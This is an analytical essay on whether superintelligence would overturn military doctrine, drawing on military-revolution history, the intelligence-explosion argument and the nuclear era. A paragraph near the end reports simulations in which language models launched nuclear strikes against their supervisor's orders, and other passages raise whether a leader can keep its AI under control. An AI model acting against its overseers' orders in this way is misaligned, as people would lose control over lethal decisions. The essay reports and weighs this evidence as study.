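# Human-Level AI as a Military Revolution and the Problem of Writing Doctrine for It

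## Doctrine, military revolutions and the singularity

Military doctrine consists of the officially approved principles and procedures that guide how an armed force fights now, with the means it has. Some strategists argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could make doctrine worthless. They think machines that match people at nearly all cognitive work, or the far more capable machines that might soon follow, would change war so much that lessons from earlier wars would no longer apply.

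Major Kyle Hopkins, an American officer, argued in *Singularity Race* (2022), his master's thesis at the US Army Command and General Staff College, that superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work) could bring the next military revolution and end American dominance if an adversary controlled it. Army doctrine in 2022 prepared soldiers for large-scale combat with physical weapons. Hopkins expected a conflict with superintelligence to depend instead on controlling minds, and he called this mismatch a significant planning gap.

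He drew that gap on a theoretical chart and did not measure it. He also chose his assumptions to maximize the risk, supposing that an adversary gets superintelligence by 2040, shares it with nobody and keeps it under control. The paper is a student thesis, and its conclusions are his own, not the Army's. It is useful here because it joins two ideas with separate histories, the historians' military revolution and the computer scientists' singularity. The claim about doctrine changes considerably depending on which idea it is based on.

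### What doctrine is and how it changes

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Publications*, the public index to American joint doctrine (doctrine for operations by more than one service), defines doctrine as "what is taught, believed, and advocated as to what is right". Since January 2019 doctrine has been official advice, with the commander's judgment paramount in all situations. A commander may therefore depart from the manuals when facing an enemy that the manuals do not cover. Vestner (2021), in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, identifies three elements of doctrine: a theory of what leads to victory, the authority that makes soldiers take it seriously, and a culture that gives them their identity. New technology can suddenly make the theory false while leaving the authority and the culture in place, which may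 help to explain why armies sometimes keep doctrine that has stopped working.

Doctrine differs from strategy, which Vestner describes as a plan that connects a state's goal with the ways of reaching it. An operating concept is an official but untested statement of how a force might fight in the future, and it may later become doctrine. For example, the choice to close a strait rather than invade the country behind it is strategy. How the navy's minelayers, submarines and aircraft work together to close it this year is doctrine. A paper on how thousands of autonomous boats might close it in 2035 is an operating concept, and it stays one until somebody has tested the idea and the navy owns the boats.

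The Joint Chiefs of Staff's November 2025 manual, *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process*, sets the rules for writing American joint doctrine. A "lead agent", such as one of the services or a regional command, writes each publication. A sponsor on the Joint Staff checks the text against policy, and the Joint Staff's doctrine division manages the timetable. The services, the combatant commands and the National Guard Bureau all comment on the draft, and any of them can call a vote on disputed text. A full revision nominally takes 300 days, including 90 for writing and about 120 for comment and negotiation. A 100-day procedure allows modest changes to particular pages, and urgent changes have a separate track.

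A revision takes those 300 days, but a publication can stay in use for longer. *Joint Warfighting*, a volume at the top of the hierarchy, dates from August 2023, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff still listed that edition alongside a dictionary dated December 2025.

Doctrine describes present means for a practical reason. The Joint Chiefs of Staff base it on "extant capabilities", lessons from operations and exercises, and validated concepts. Commanders use a master list of tasks to plan, train and report their units' readiness, and every task on that list cites a joint publication as its source. If the publication described weapons that nobody owned, units would have to report on tasks they could not practise.

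Part of Hopkins's complaint is true of any doctrine. The Army's 2022 manuals did not prepare soldiers for superintelligence because nobody had one. The 2025 manual does make a little room for the future, in new "futures chapters" on emerging practices and possible challenges. The complaint has force if superintelligence could arrive and spread faster than doctrine writers can respond, or if its arrival would leave them with nothing reliable to write. History bears on the first possibility, and the idea of a singularity bears on the second.

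### Military revolutions and revolutions in military affairs

Murray and Knox (2001), in *Thinking about revolutions in warfare*, trace the idea of a military revolution to a 1955 lecture by the British historian Michael Roberts. Roberts argued that in the early seventeenth century Sweden, under King Gustavus Adolphus, had swept away the older ways of organising armies and fighting battles. The other source of current thinking is the work of Soviet military theorists.

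In the opening chapter of *The Dynamics of Military Revolution, 1300-2050*, Knox and Murray (2001) distinguish military revolutions from revolutions in military affairs (RMAs). Vast social and political changes drive a military revolution, which no single state directs and which alters both the purpose of war and how people fight it. An RMA is smaller. Armed forces direct it themselves by combining new technology with new tactics and organisation, usually with great difficulty and ambiguous results. *On the Precipice of a New Era of Warfare*, a Modern War Institute essay by Lieutenant Colonel John F. Morris, lists the five military revolutions on which, according to Knox and Murray, historians broadly agree. The table adds changes in fighting that Morris or Murray connects with each.

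| Military revolution | Associated changes in fighting |
|---|---|
| The modern state and its military institutions, seventeenth century | Standing regiments, drilled to hold under fire |
| The French Revolution | Mass armies in dispersed, fast-moving corps |
| The Industrial Revolution | Movement by rail, orders by telegraph, machine guns |
| The First World War, which combined the previous three | Combined-arms tactics, aircraft, motor vehicles |
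| Nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles | Limits on large wars, out of fear of nuclear use |

The French case shows how an RMA can build on a larger military revolution. The revolutionary government called up the nation in 1793, and Napoleon inherited an army that was at first several times the size of his opponents'. Nationalism made the men less likely to desert, so his generals could let them forage instead of tying them to supply wagons and a few good roads. This let the army spread out and march fast. No general had planned the political changes, but the soldiers themselves developed the corps and their methods of movement, which made up the RMA.

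Later writers treat the list of five as firmer than it is. Murray, one of the two historians who drew it up, has since placed the present in it in more than one way. According to Champion's *The Sixth Military-Revolution*, Murray described a sixth revolution in a 2017 book. Murray's *Thoughts on RMAs and the Rise of the West*, a paper for a Japanese conference in 2021, counts five again, but it begins the first in the fifteenth century and replaces nuclear weapons as the fifth with a combination of science, information technology and communications that has gathered speed since the end of the Second World War. Calling superintelligence the "next" revolution assumes that the current one is over. On Murray's 2021 account, AI looks more like a late stage of a revolution that is already some eighty years old.

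*Cavalry to Computer*, a National Interest article by the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich, offers a more usable test for the smaller kind of change. It requires four elements: a new technology, military systems that use it, new ways of operating, and organisations that have adapted to both. (Krepinevich writes "military revolution" for what Knox and Murray call an RMA.) Technology alone is not enough. At Cambrai in November 1917 the British attacked with nearly five hundred tanks, supported by aircraft, and broke the German line on a front of twelve kilometres within hours, but they had made no plans to exploit such a fast breakthrough. Krepinevich does not count even the Gulf War of 1991 as a revolution, although American forces defeated Iraq's army in a hundred hours of ground fighting. They used about as many laser-guided bombs as they had over Southeast Asia in 1972, some nine thousand,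 and he saw no dramatic change in their doctrine or organisation. Murray counts the same war as one of a series of RMAs since 1945, and this disagreement about a past war gives reason to doubt experts who announce the next revolution.

Armies are also slow to notice a military revolution. Both sides in the American Civil War quickly made use of the railway and the telegraph, but Krepinevich points out that years of fighting passed before either understood how far rifled weapons had invalidated Napoleonic tactics. *Signs of a Revolution*, in Air and Space Forces Magazine, objects that no RMA has made earlier weapons completely obsolete, and that people were still being shot with ordinary bullets fifty years into the nuclear age. By Krepinevich's test, human-level AI would supply only the technology. How quickly the other three elements followed would depend on how much of the work they require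 the AI could do itself.

Hopkins draws a harsher lesson from the same history, that military revolutions tend to replace the dominant power with whoever first uses the new advantage. But he also says that the advantage lasts only until others adopt it, and the historians agree. France's enemies copied much of what Napoleon's armies did, formed an alliance and restored the balance of power. Murray gives a stronger example from the Renaissance. Machiavelli, impressed by French cannon in Italy, wrote that artillery could destroy any wall in a few days. Within a few decades, engineers had responded with low, thick, angled fortifications (the first stood at Civitavecchia in 1515) that gave the defence a significant advantage for two centuries. Murray concludes that any immediate military or technical advantage is "a wasting asset".

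If AI followed this pattern, doctrine would suffer for a decade or two and then recover. For the stronger claim to hold, AI would have to break the pattern by creating a lead that helps the leader get further ahead, as the theory of an intelligence explosion describes.

### The intelligence explosion and the singularity

Hopkins defines human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), as AI that can apply knowledge across contexts and equals a human in most cognitive domains. Vestner requires an ability to reason over a wide range of domains as the human mind does. A system could meet one definition but not the other, because Hopkins sets a standard of performance and Vestner one of breadth. Hopkins adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest.

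The step from human-level AI to superintelligence rests on an argument by the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Hopkins assumes that this condition holds.

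Good's argument shows that improvement could lead to further improvement, but not how fast or for how long. Two examples with invented numbers both satisfy his premises. In the first, the original machine takes twelve months to design its successor, and each successor needs half the time of the one before. The design times run 12, 6, 3 months and so on, and any number of generations fits within 24 months. In the second, the gains shrink. The first redesign doubles capability, the next adds 50 per cent, the next 25 per cent, and so on, so capability levels off at just under five times where it began. The outcome depends on whether each round of improvement makes the next easier or harder. That depends on things outside the argument, such as how much computing power and how many slow experiments a round requires.

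The two cases have opposite implications for Murray's wasting asset. A rival who starts a year late can catch up if the gains shrink, but if design times keep halving, the leader may be dozens of generations ahead by the end of that year.

The word "singularity" comes into this debate through a 1993 essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who expected people to create superhuman intelligence and an intelligence explosion to follow. His central point was that past the singularity, the old models of how the world works have to be discarded. Hopkins uses this idea in his own definition, in which technology changes so fast that all predictions from current or historical trends become irrelevant.

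This makes the singularity a claim about prediction as well as about power, and arguments about doctrine often treat the two as one. The claim about power is that whoever has superintelligence will beat whoever lacks it, so forces that fight by today's doctrine will lose. The claim about prediction is that nobody can work out before the event what fighting will be like after it. Both are reasons to distrust current doctrine, but they lead to different advice. If the claim about power is right, a staff could in principle start writing new doctrine now, since it would know roughly what that doctrine had to counter, but if the claim about prediction is right, the new doctrine would be guesswork.

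The strong claim about prediction also undermines the claim about power. If every model fails, so does any model used to predict who will win. It is therefore inconsistent to claim that the singularity will void all doctrine and then describe the weapons that will decide the war, because that description also relies on a model.

Murray and Knox had called military revolutions "uncontrollable, unpredictable, and unforeseeable". Hopkins replies with Nassim Taleb's idea of the black swan, a rare event of extreme impact that looks predictable afterwards. Taleb argues that such events surprise people because nobody took the possibility seriously, not because nobody thought of it. Locked cockpit doors, for example, would have stopped the attacks of 11 September 2001 if anyone had insisted on them in time. This is a fair answer for surprises that existing knowledge can describe, but it doesn't help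 with an event beyond which existing knowledge fails, and Hopkins doesn't claim otherwise. He sets the singularity aside as impossible to plan for, except as a goal an adversary might pursue, and confines his analysis to the period between the arrival of superintelligence and the singularity. His case against Army doctrine is therefore a claim about power, and the title of his thesis is stronger than his argument requires.

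Military authors often write "AGI" where they mean superintelligence. Hopkins defines both terms, and the capabilities he analyses all belong to superintelligence, but he recommends that governments regulate AGI, whose creation he treats as one of the most decisive points in human history. His own timetable puts AGI as much as five years before superintelligence. That gap matters for doctrine because the two might have different military uses. Human-level AI might give a headquarters as many competent staff officers as it had computers to run them on, and existing doctrine already contains a good deal of guidance for such officers. Superintelligence might find moves that no officer would think of. The border between the two is blurred, however. Bostrom counts a large organisation of ordinary minds as a "collective" superintelligence, since it can do what no member could do alone (a Moon landing,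 in Hopkins's example), and by that definition a million cooperating copies of a human-level system might already qualify.

"Battlefield singularity" is a separate term that Vestner uses for combat that AI has accelerated until humans can no longer follow or control it. Narrow systems that do one job very quickly could cause this, so it requires neither AGI nor an intelligence explosion.

### The state of AI in October 2026

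As of 7 October 2026, AI systems do a growing share of AI research, but the evidence does not show the self-sustaining loop that Good described. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI (September 2026), in *Research acceleration*, claimed an "automated research intern" that completes well-defined tasks of a few days while people set the priorities. Over half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention, as Help Net Security (September 2026) noted in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Outside the companies, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended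 AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Epoch AI (September 2026), in a data insight on its index of AI capabilities, found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That growth is fast but steady, whereas a runaway loop should make it accelerate. Forecasts differ by decades, partly because they concern different events. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI building its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60 per cent, according to The Decoder (May 2026), in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...*. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus (July 2026), in its list of questions on AGI, put the first general AI system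 in October 2032. The median expert of the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, said 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming that AGI arrives this century, though the institute has also said that this expert is probably underestimating progress by a wide margin.

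## How nuclear weapons overturned doctrine, 1945 to the early 1960s

Strategists who expect AI to overturn doctrine often cite the atomic bomb as the precedent. In 1945 the bomb invalidated an assumption so basic that doctrine had to be rewritten, but for some years officers kept giving advice that depended on it. They then wrote new doctrines without anyone having experience of fighting a nuclear war, and some of those doctrines failed too.

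### Brodie's argument

Six months after Hiroshima, Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946) tried to work out in *The Absolute Weapon* what the bomb meant for war and diplomacy. Bernard Brodie, the Yale strategist who edited the book, wrote its two chapters on war. General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, had a copy of the February draft.

Brodie observed that before the atomic bomb, defence against bombardment had meant shooting down as many attackers as possible and withstanding the rest. The defenders' best day of the German V-1 flying bomb campaign was 28 August 1944, when they shot down 97 of the 101 bombs that approached England and only four reached London. Brodie remarked that if those four had been atomic bombs, the survivors would not have considered the record good.

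Air superiority lost its protective value for a similar reason. An air force with ordinary bombs has to hit the same targets repeatedly, so it needs roughly nine in ten planes to return from each raid. With atomic bombs, a single plane could wreck a city, and the attacker could accept losing the plane. A plane that did not have to return could also fly much farther. A larger stockpile would bring little security either. If 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy either country's economy, a country with 6,000 would gain little from the extra bombs.

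The military establishment had existed mainly to win wars, but Brodie (1946) wrote in *Implications for Military Policy*, the book's second chapter, that "From now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had called the bomb a weapon for aggressors. Brodie replied that this was true only if the aggressor had no need to fear retaliation. A country that destroyed its enemy's cities and lost its own a few days later would suffer more damage than any defeated nation in history, so victory would not be worth it. Even without certainty, a good chance of retaliation would be enough to deter an attack. The first job of American forces was therefore to make sure that they could strike back after an attack, an ability that strategists now call a second-strike capability.

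General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, still wanted to measure air power largely by how well an air force could expand once war began. Brodie called this "pre-atomic thinking". Expansion needed factories and recruits, and both were in cities that would be destroyed in the first days of a war. The forces would have to fight with the people and weapons they already had.

Some of the new advice was no better, such as proposals to rebuild American cities as long ribbons or scattered cells. Some of the planners estimated the cost at 300 billion dollars. Brodie replied that one bomb could largely destroy a city three miles square, and three bombs could destroy the same city stretched into a strip nine miles long and one mile wide. The two extra bombs would cost almost nothing compared with moving the city.

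The table shows how the main assumptions of the Second World War had fared by the early 1960s.

| Assumption in 1945 | By the early 1960s |
|---|---|
| Shooting down most attackers protects a city | Failed against nuclear attack |
| Air superiority keeps the homeland safe | Failed against nuclear attack |
| A bigger arsenal gives the upper hand | Failed once each side could ruin the other |
| Industry and recruits can build up after war starts | Failed for nuclear war, held for Korea |
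| Armies must concentrate to win battles | In doubt for nuclear war, held for Korea |
| Somebody has to take and hold ground | Held |
| Ships carry most of an overseas army's supplies | Held |

Brodie himself predicted the last two. He expected that victors would still need to invade and occupy, and he thought the gap in carrying capacity between ships and planes would matter for at least fifty years. Well before anyone had built a missile submarine, he also suggested that a fleet armed with atomic bombs and hidden in the ocean would make an aggressor hesitate.

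Brodie was wrong about the battlefield. He expected bombs to remain scarce and to fall on cities, because a nuclear explosion needs a minimum amount of material and would be excessive against dispersed forces. Fifteen years later the Army fielded the Davy Crockett, a 150-pound rocket with a miniature atomic warhead and a range of a mile and a quarter, meant for battalion commanders. *Brodie at the Beginning* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) concludes that he made some incorrect predictions but that nobody was more prescient, which seems fair.

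### The Pentomic division

*The US Army Between Korea and Vietnam* (Bacevich, 1986) describes how the Army tried to prepare for a battlefield full of small nuclear weapons. Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, relied on the threat of nuclear bombing to keep the peace, and he cut the Army's budget and manpower. Many people doubted that the country still needed a large land force. This gave the Army a pressing reason besides the Soviet threat to adopt nuclear weapons, which was to look modern.

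Planners first had to make units smaller, because a reinforced regiment made an attractive nuclear target and a division that lost one would be almost useless. General James Gavin wanted units small enough for the division to survive losing one to a single blast, yet large enough to fight alone. The planners chose the "battle group", an enlarged battalion with its own mortars, scouts, medics and mechanics. A division had five battle groups, each with five companies of five platoons, hence the name "Pentomic". The 101st Airborne Division converted first, in the autumn of 1956. The new design cut an airborne division from just over 17,000 soldiers to 11,486.

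An attack would begin with nuclear warheads blasting a gap in the enemy's line. Troops would then drive through it in column, with little fighting left to do. In defence, the battle groups would hold separate patches of ground three to five miles apart, chosen to block the enemy's supply routes. Their guns and means of finding targets could not cover the ground between them, so an enemy could pass through and surround them.

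Bacevich thinks poorly of both ideas. The attack reminds him of British and French plans in the First World War, which also relied mainly on bombardment. The defence could succeed only with early and liberal use of nuclear weapons. A surrounded battle group would draw the enemy into a dense mass that made a good target, but a nuclear strike would hit the battle group as well.

The Army experimented with live nuclear bombs. In spring 1953, according to *The Pentomic Transition*, eight volunteers sat in trenches 2,000 metres from a 51.5-kiloton explosion (a kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT), and all of them survived. Two brigades waited farther back to attack past the blast site. In 1955 the Army placed an armoured force, Task Force Razor, 3,000 metres from a 30-kiloton device in Nevada. Its tanks opened fire within half a minute of the explosion and were advancing eight minutes after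 it. The reporters who watched were impressed.

The Army's classified report on the 1955 exercise called it "an unrealistic maneuver". Positioning the vehicles had taken days, and the organisers had postponed the test three times to get the right weather. For half an hour before the blast, the crews sat sealed in their vehicles with engines and radios off, unable to see, move or shoot. Radiation inside the leading tanks reached 10 roentgens an hour about 890 metres from the centre of the explosion, and the commander had to turn away from his objective. More than 100 wheeled vehicles, which the force needed for supplies, repairs and casualties, took no part. Organisers of a later test cared more about showing the Army at its best than about learning anything. These exercises showed that men and tanks could survive near a small nuclear explosion if they had time to prepare, but did not show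 that a division could fight through several.

Field exercises without bombs exposed more basic faults. The design had removed a layer of headquarters, so a division commander might have to direct up to sixteen units himself. The division could not supply itself for long, and commanders took men from fighting units to keep support units going. The airborne version replaced its tanks, armoured carriers and all cannon larger than 105 millimetres with unarmoured antitank weapons and Honest John rockets, which carried nuclear warheads and were not very accurate. Without authorisation to use nuclear weapons, the division was short of firepower. Better conventional equipment was slow to arrive, partly because missiles and nuclear weapons took more than 43 per cent of the Army's research and development effort in the 1957 budget year, against 4.5 per cent for vehicles and 4.3 per cent for artillery.

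The idea of removing a level of headquarters has continued to attract reformers. In 1995, when planners thought information technology might make the battalion headquarters redundant, *Lessons from the Past and a Vision of the Future* (Terpeluk, 1995) re-examined the Pentomic case.

The Army had justified the Pentomic division by assuming that only Americans could make nuclear weapons small, accurate and numerous enough for land combat. By the late 1950s the Soviets had such weapons too, so any American nuclear strike might provoke one in return. Colonel William DePuy, replying to a 1959 argument among officers, concluded that the only rational purpose of these weapons was to prevent the enemy from winning by using his own. The Army dropped the Pentomic division and its battle groups when John Kennedy became president in 1961, only about five years after the first conversion.

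Senior officers were scathing about the Pentomic division, but most waited years to say so, until its architects had retired and criticism was safe. General Paul Freeman thanked God that the Army never had to go to war with it. No Pentomic division ever fought, so nobody knows how one would have done in a nuclear war. The evidence better supports the complaint that it was bad at non-nuclear war, which the Army had also promised it could fight. Bacevich, himself an Army officer, blames the struggle for budgets and prestige at least as much as the technology. His account weakens the precedent a little, because the new weapon may have exposed the old doctrine's flaws while institutional anxiety produced the bad replacement.

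### From massive retaliation to flexible response

In October 1953 Eisenhower's National Security Council approved NSC 162/2, a basic policy that treated nuclear weapons as available for use like other munitions and rested American security on the ability to inflict "massive retaliatory damage". Cost was part of the attraction. Eisenhower's officials believed that heavy defence spending would weaken the economy on which security depended, and nuclear weapons seemed to provide more deterrence for the money than army divisions did.

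John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, presented the policy publicly on 12 January 1954. In the speech, reprinted in part by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said that the United States wanted "a maximum deterrent at a bearable cost". He said that local defence would always be important but could not contain the communist armies by itself, so the United States would rely mainly on a great capacity to retaliate instantly, at places of its choosing. Ten weeks later, Time's *The New Focus* (1954) reported that the country was still confused about what he had meant. According to Time's *Emphasis on Capacity*, Dulles then told reporters that he had never said the United States would retaliate instantly, only that it must have the capacity to do so. Some vagueness can help a deterrent threat, but it left soldiers unsure which wars to prepare for.

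NSC 162/2 had already identified the policy's main weakness. It anticipated a time of "nuclear plenty", when each side could inflict unacceptable damage on the other and neither would want to start a general war. American nuclear power would then do less to deter small attacks in distant places. The paper proposed diplomatic, economic and covert action as a remedy, but did not specify who would fight if that failed.

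The hydrogen bomb brought that time closer. In November 1952 the United States exploded a hydrogen device of about ten megatons (ten million tons of TNT), roughly 500 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. Brodie had noted that the radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of the energy released. By that rule, the hydrogen device had about eight times the Nagasaki bomb's radius of destruction and could destroy 63 times the area. Oppenheimer had estimated that the Nagasaki bomb could destroy ten square miles, so a ten-megaton bomb could destroy about 630, more than the 365 square miles of New York, for which Brodie had allowed ten atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953 and a far more powerful type in 1955. From then on, a few bombers that got through could do damage that had once required a large raid, and an American threat to start a nuclear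 war over a minor attack became hard to believe.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) dates the loss of much of the American advantage to the early 1960s. The United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1962, so that date is too early by numbers alone. But by Brodie's reasoning about 2,000 bombs and 6,000, the Soviets needed only enough surviving weapons to destroy American cities, not numerical parity.

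The replacement was "flexible response", the idea that the United States should have forces able to fight at whatever level an enemy chose. Its best-known advocate was General Maxwell Taylor, who as the Army's chief of staff from 1955 to 1959 had also introduced the Pentomic division. Kennedy adopted the idea, and the Army turned with equal enthusiasm to counterinsurgency. After Vietnam it adopted a doctrine called Active Defense, and within about six years it had moved on to AirLand Battle. Bacevich complains that the country's interests and the threats to them had hardly changed over this period. If doctrine changes this often without a new weapon as important as the bomb, some of the turnover in the 1950s probably had little to do with nuclear weapons.

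### What survived, and how long the theory took

While planners redesigned the Army for nuclear war, it kept fighting non-nuclear wars. American commanders fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953 without using nuclear weapons, though some people believed these could have decided the war, and the Army fought without them again in Vietnam. Bacevich describes American combat since 1945 as traditional and even somewhat old-fashioned, and an infantryman of 1944 would have recognised most of it.

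Brodie had doubted that a major war would stay non-nuclear, because he could not see how fear of retaliation could be strong enough to prevent use of the bomb but too weak to prevent the war. He was writing about wars between powers that could both make bombs, and the United States and the Soviet Union fought no such war in this period. But their mutual fear did not prevent wars in which only one side had nuclear weapons, or in which a nuclear power supported another army. Armies still needed doctrine for infantry, artillery and supply to fight those wars.

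Alliances survived too, and they limited what nuclear doctrine could require. During the Korean War the United States raised its force in Europe from one division to five because it feared a Soviet attack there. Colonel Arthur Collins, who debated nuclear doctrine in the Army's professional magazine in 1959, warned that a "limited" nuclear war might be a holocaust for the people living where it took place. He wrote that relying too much on such weapons would encourage allies to become neutral and tell the Americans to go home. He later recalled an exercise that used a 500-kiloton weapon between Stuttgart and Munich, in which the organisers dismissed his question about the damage.

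The central idea of deterrence came early, but governments took much longer to build forces around it and to accept that the other side would do the same. Brodie had the idea within six months of Hiroshima. Policy changed more slowly. Fujimoto and Benz describe it moving from preserving an American lead, to interest in striking first, to secure retaliatory forces, and in the early 1960s to mutual assured destruction, the view that neither side could win a nuclear war and so neither should start one. The economist Thomas Schelling's account of arms control, in which enemies can both gain by limiting some weapons, dates from 1961. If a stable theory of deterrence has to include these later ideas, it took about fifteen years to form. Even then the American and Soviet governments kept looking for an advantage, with several warheads on each missile and better defences, which they did not limit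 by treaty until 1972.

### The case for and against the analogy

Fujimoto and Benz offer the nuclear record as a guide to military AI for three reasons. The dangers may be comparable in scale, no other case shows rival superpowers building verifiable agreements in such detail, and AI researchers already know the basic concepts. They suggest that a reader could substitute AI for nuclear weapons in their short history of the Cold War. The record is also relevant to doctrine because the 1950s show that experienced officers can recognise a revolution in technology and still write bad advice about it, and nothing about that failure was specific to nuclear weapons.

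In an article, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison note that governments developed nuclear weapons while private companies lead in AI, that AI is digital rather than physical, and that it changes faster. Training the most advanced models takes enormous data centres, so AI has a physical side too, but the difference still matters for inspection. When a treaty banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked alike from outside, inspectors could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. No existing instrument can detect a model's dangerous abilities in this way.

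A larger difference is that Brodie wrote his essay after the bomb had gone off three times, so he could begin with measured areas of destruction. Most of his argument follows from a few such facts and an assumption about human fear. We have no comparable measurements for human-level AI. A strategist writing about it now is closer to one writing in 1939, when physicists had split the uranium atom but nobody had built a bomb or measured what one would do to a city.

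This difference makes the nuclear case a poor source of specific lessons, because AI may have no equivalent of a secure retaliatory force for a theorist like Brodie to describe. But it also makes the general warning more serious. The Army knew the physical effects of its nuclear weapons fairly well and still misjudged how troops would move, eat and take orders around them. Officers writing doctrine for AI would face the same problems without knowing the effects of AI.

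The bomb also did nothing until a person decided to use it, so strategists could concentrate on what those people wanted and feared. An AI system might choose actions itself. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which language models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. The simulations used invented crises and older models, so they are weak evidence of how often a deployed system would disobey, but nuclear strategists never had to consider whether a warhead would follow instructions. Agency might also help, because a capable AI, unlike a bomb, might suggest a better way to organise a division or find faults in a new doctrine before anyone built a force around it.

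Deterrence stabilised partly because, past a certain point, more bombs made little difference, and a country that was behind could still deter one that was ahead. It is unclear whether AI has such a point. If a force with somewhat better AI gains only a modest edge, rivals can tolerate being second, and the nuclear record is encouraging. In an intelligence explosion, being second could become steadily more dangerous. Whether nuclear weapons would still deter in that case depends on whether AI could find or disable them.

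Even in the 1950s, weapons could go out of date faster than the Army could field them. The Army's first atomic cannon fired a nuclear shell in May 1953 and reached Europe within months. But it weighed 83 tons and had a range of only 17 miles, and Bacevich calls it obsolete as soon as it arrived. The Army took about five years to adopt the Pentomic division, find its faults and begin to replace it. If AI advances as quickly as Kissinger and Allison expect, the systems a doctrine covers could be replaced before a trial that long ended.

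## Decades of weapons development in a few years

Weapons improved at an ordinary pace during the Pentomic division's short life. One argument that AI could make doctrine obsolete is that this pace might rise tenfold. AI systems would first speed up AI research, then the rest of science and engineering. A country slightly ahead in AI would soon be decades ahead in weapons, and officers on the other side would be using manuals written for an earlier era.

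### From automated research to a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He begins with AI research because people do it at computers, so a sufficiently able AI could take over the whole job. Soon after AI can do this work at all, he expects there to be the equivalent of 100 million researchers, each working at 100 times human speed. They would have to share a limited supply of computers for their experiments, so he estimates that a million times more research effort would make progress only about ten times faster. Better algorithms have been making AI training roughly three times more efficient each year. Ten years of that in one year would be a 100,000-fold gain, which he compares to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or in his analogy, from a preschooler to a smart high-school student.

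The tenfold figure could be too high because ideas get harder to find as a field matures. Aschenbrenner answers with a rough calculation that algorithms became about 100 times more efficient over four years, while the research staff of a leading company grew perhaps tenfold. If a hundredfold gain in efficiency requires only ten times more researchers, each gain makes it possible to run more than enough AI researchers to produce the next. But he counts only people, and the companies' supply of computers also multiplied in those years. He himself calls computing power the most important bottleneck. His friend James Bradbury raised a similar doubt, because universities have tens of thousands of machine-learning researchers yet contribute little to the most advanced models, apparently for lack of computers. Aschenbrenner replies that most of them worked on other problems and did not know what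 the companies knew, though both explanations could be true.

He then extends the speed-up from AI research to weapons, arguing that a billion superintelligent scientists, engineers and robot technicians would do a century of research and development in less than a decade. He asks readers to imagine the military history of the twentieth century at that speed, with horses and trenches giving way to tank armies in a couple of years and nuclear missiles arriving a couple of years later. He used to think that the need for robots to do physical work would hold everything back, but he now expects a delay of a few years at most, because he regards the remaining problems in robotics as mainly software problems. He concedes that physical testing is slower than simulation, and that production would take time to build up before robots could build their own factories.

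The final step turns a lead in AI into a lead on the battlefield. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, which he puts at 20 to 30 years of technology. The arithmetic works for a lead of two or three years, which at ten times the usual speed would equal 20 or 30 years of development. He also writes that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, but three months at that speed would equal only two and a half years. For this claim he relies on a different mechanism, in which the first superintelligent systems might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking them, before anyone had built much new hardware. He extends the claim to nuclear forces, where it is much more controversial.

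Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this outlook the "dominance doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, using "doctrine" to mean a school of thought. They point out that it assumes the leader can keep its own AI under control. It also assumes that any lead will keep growing once AI does the research, which is not certain. Suppose that two countries both speed up tenfold, one of them a year later than the other. The gap between their weapons grows from one year of ordinary progress to ten, and then stays there. It keeps growing only if each improvement in AI raises the speed again. The country that is behind might also catch up by theft. Aschenbrenner himself warns that China could copy American algorithms, or the finished AI, unless the companies improve their security.

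### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, reached a similar figure for biology in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can direct work in the real world. He predicts that it would make discoveries at least ten times faster, fitting the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He calls this the "compressed 21st century", but he is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into a single year.

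Amodei's reason is that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. He argues that a large group of brilliant people would greatly speed up work on hundreds of problems, but a shortage of real-world data and various social factors would hold them back, more in some fields than in others. For the same reason, he expects AI that builds better AI to have a smaller effect than readers might imagine. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* saw no argument for why AI should stop near the level of the best humans. If it went much further, a tenfold speed-up might be too low an estimate.

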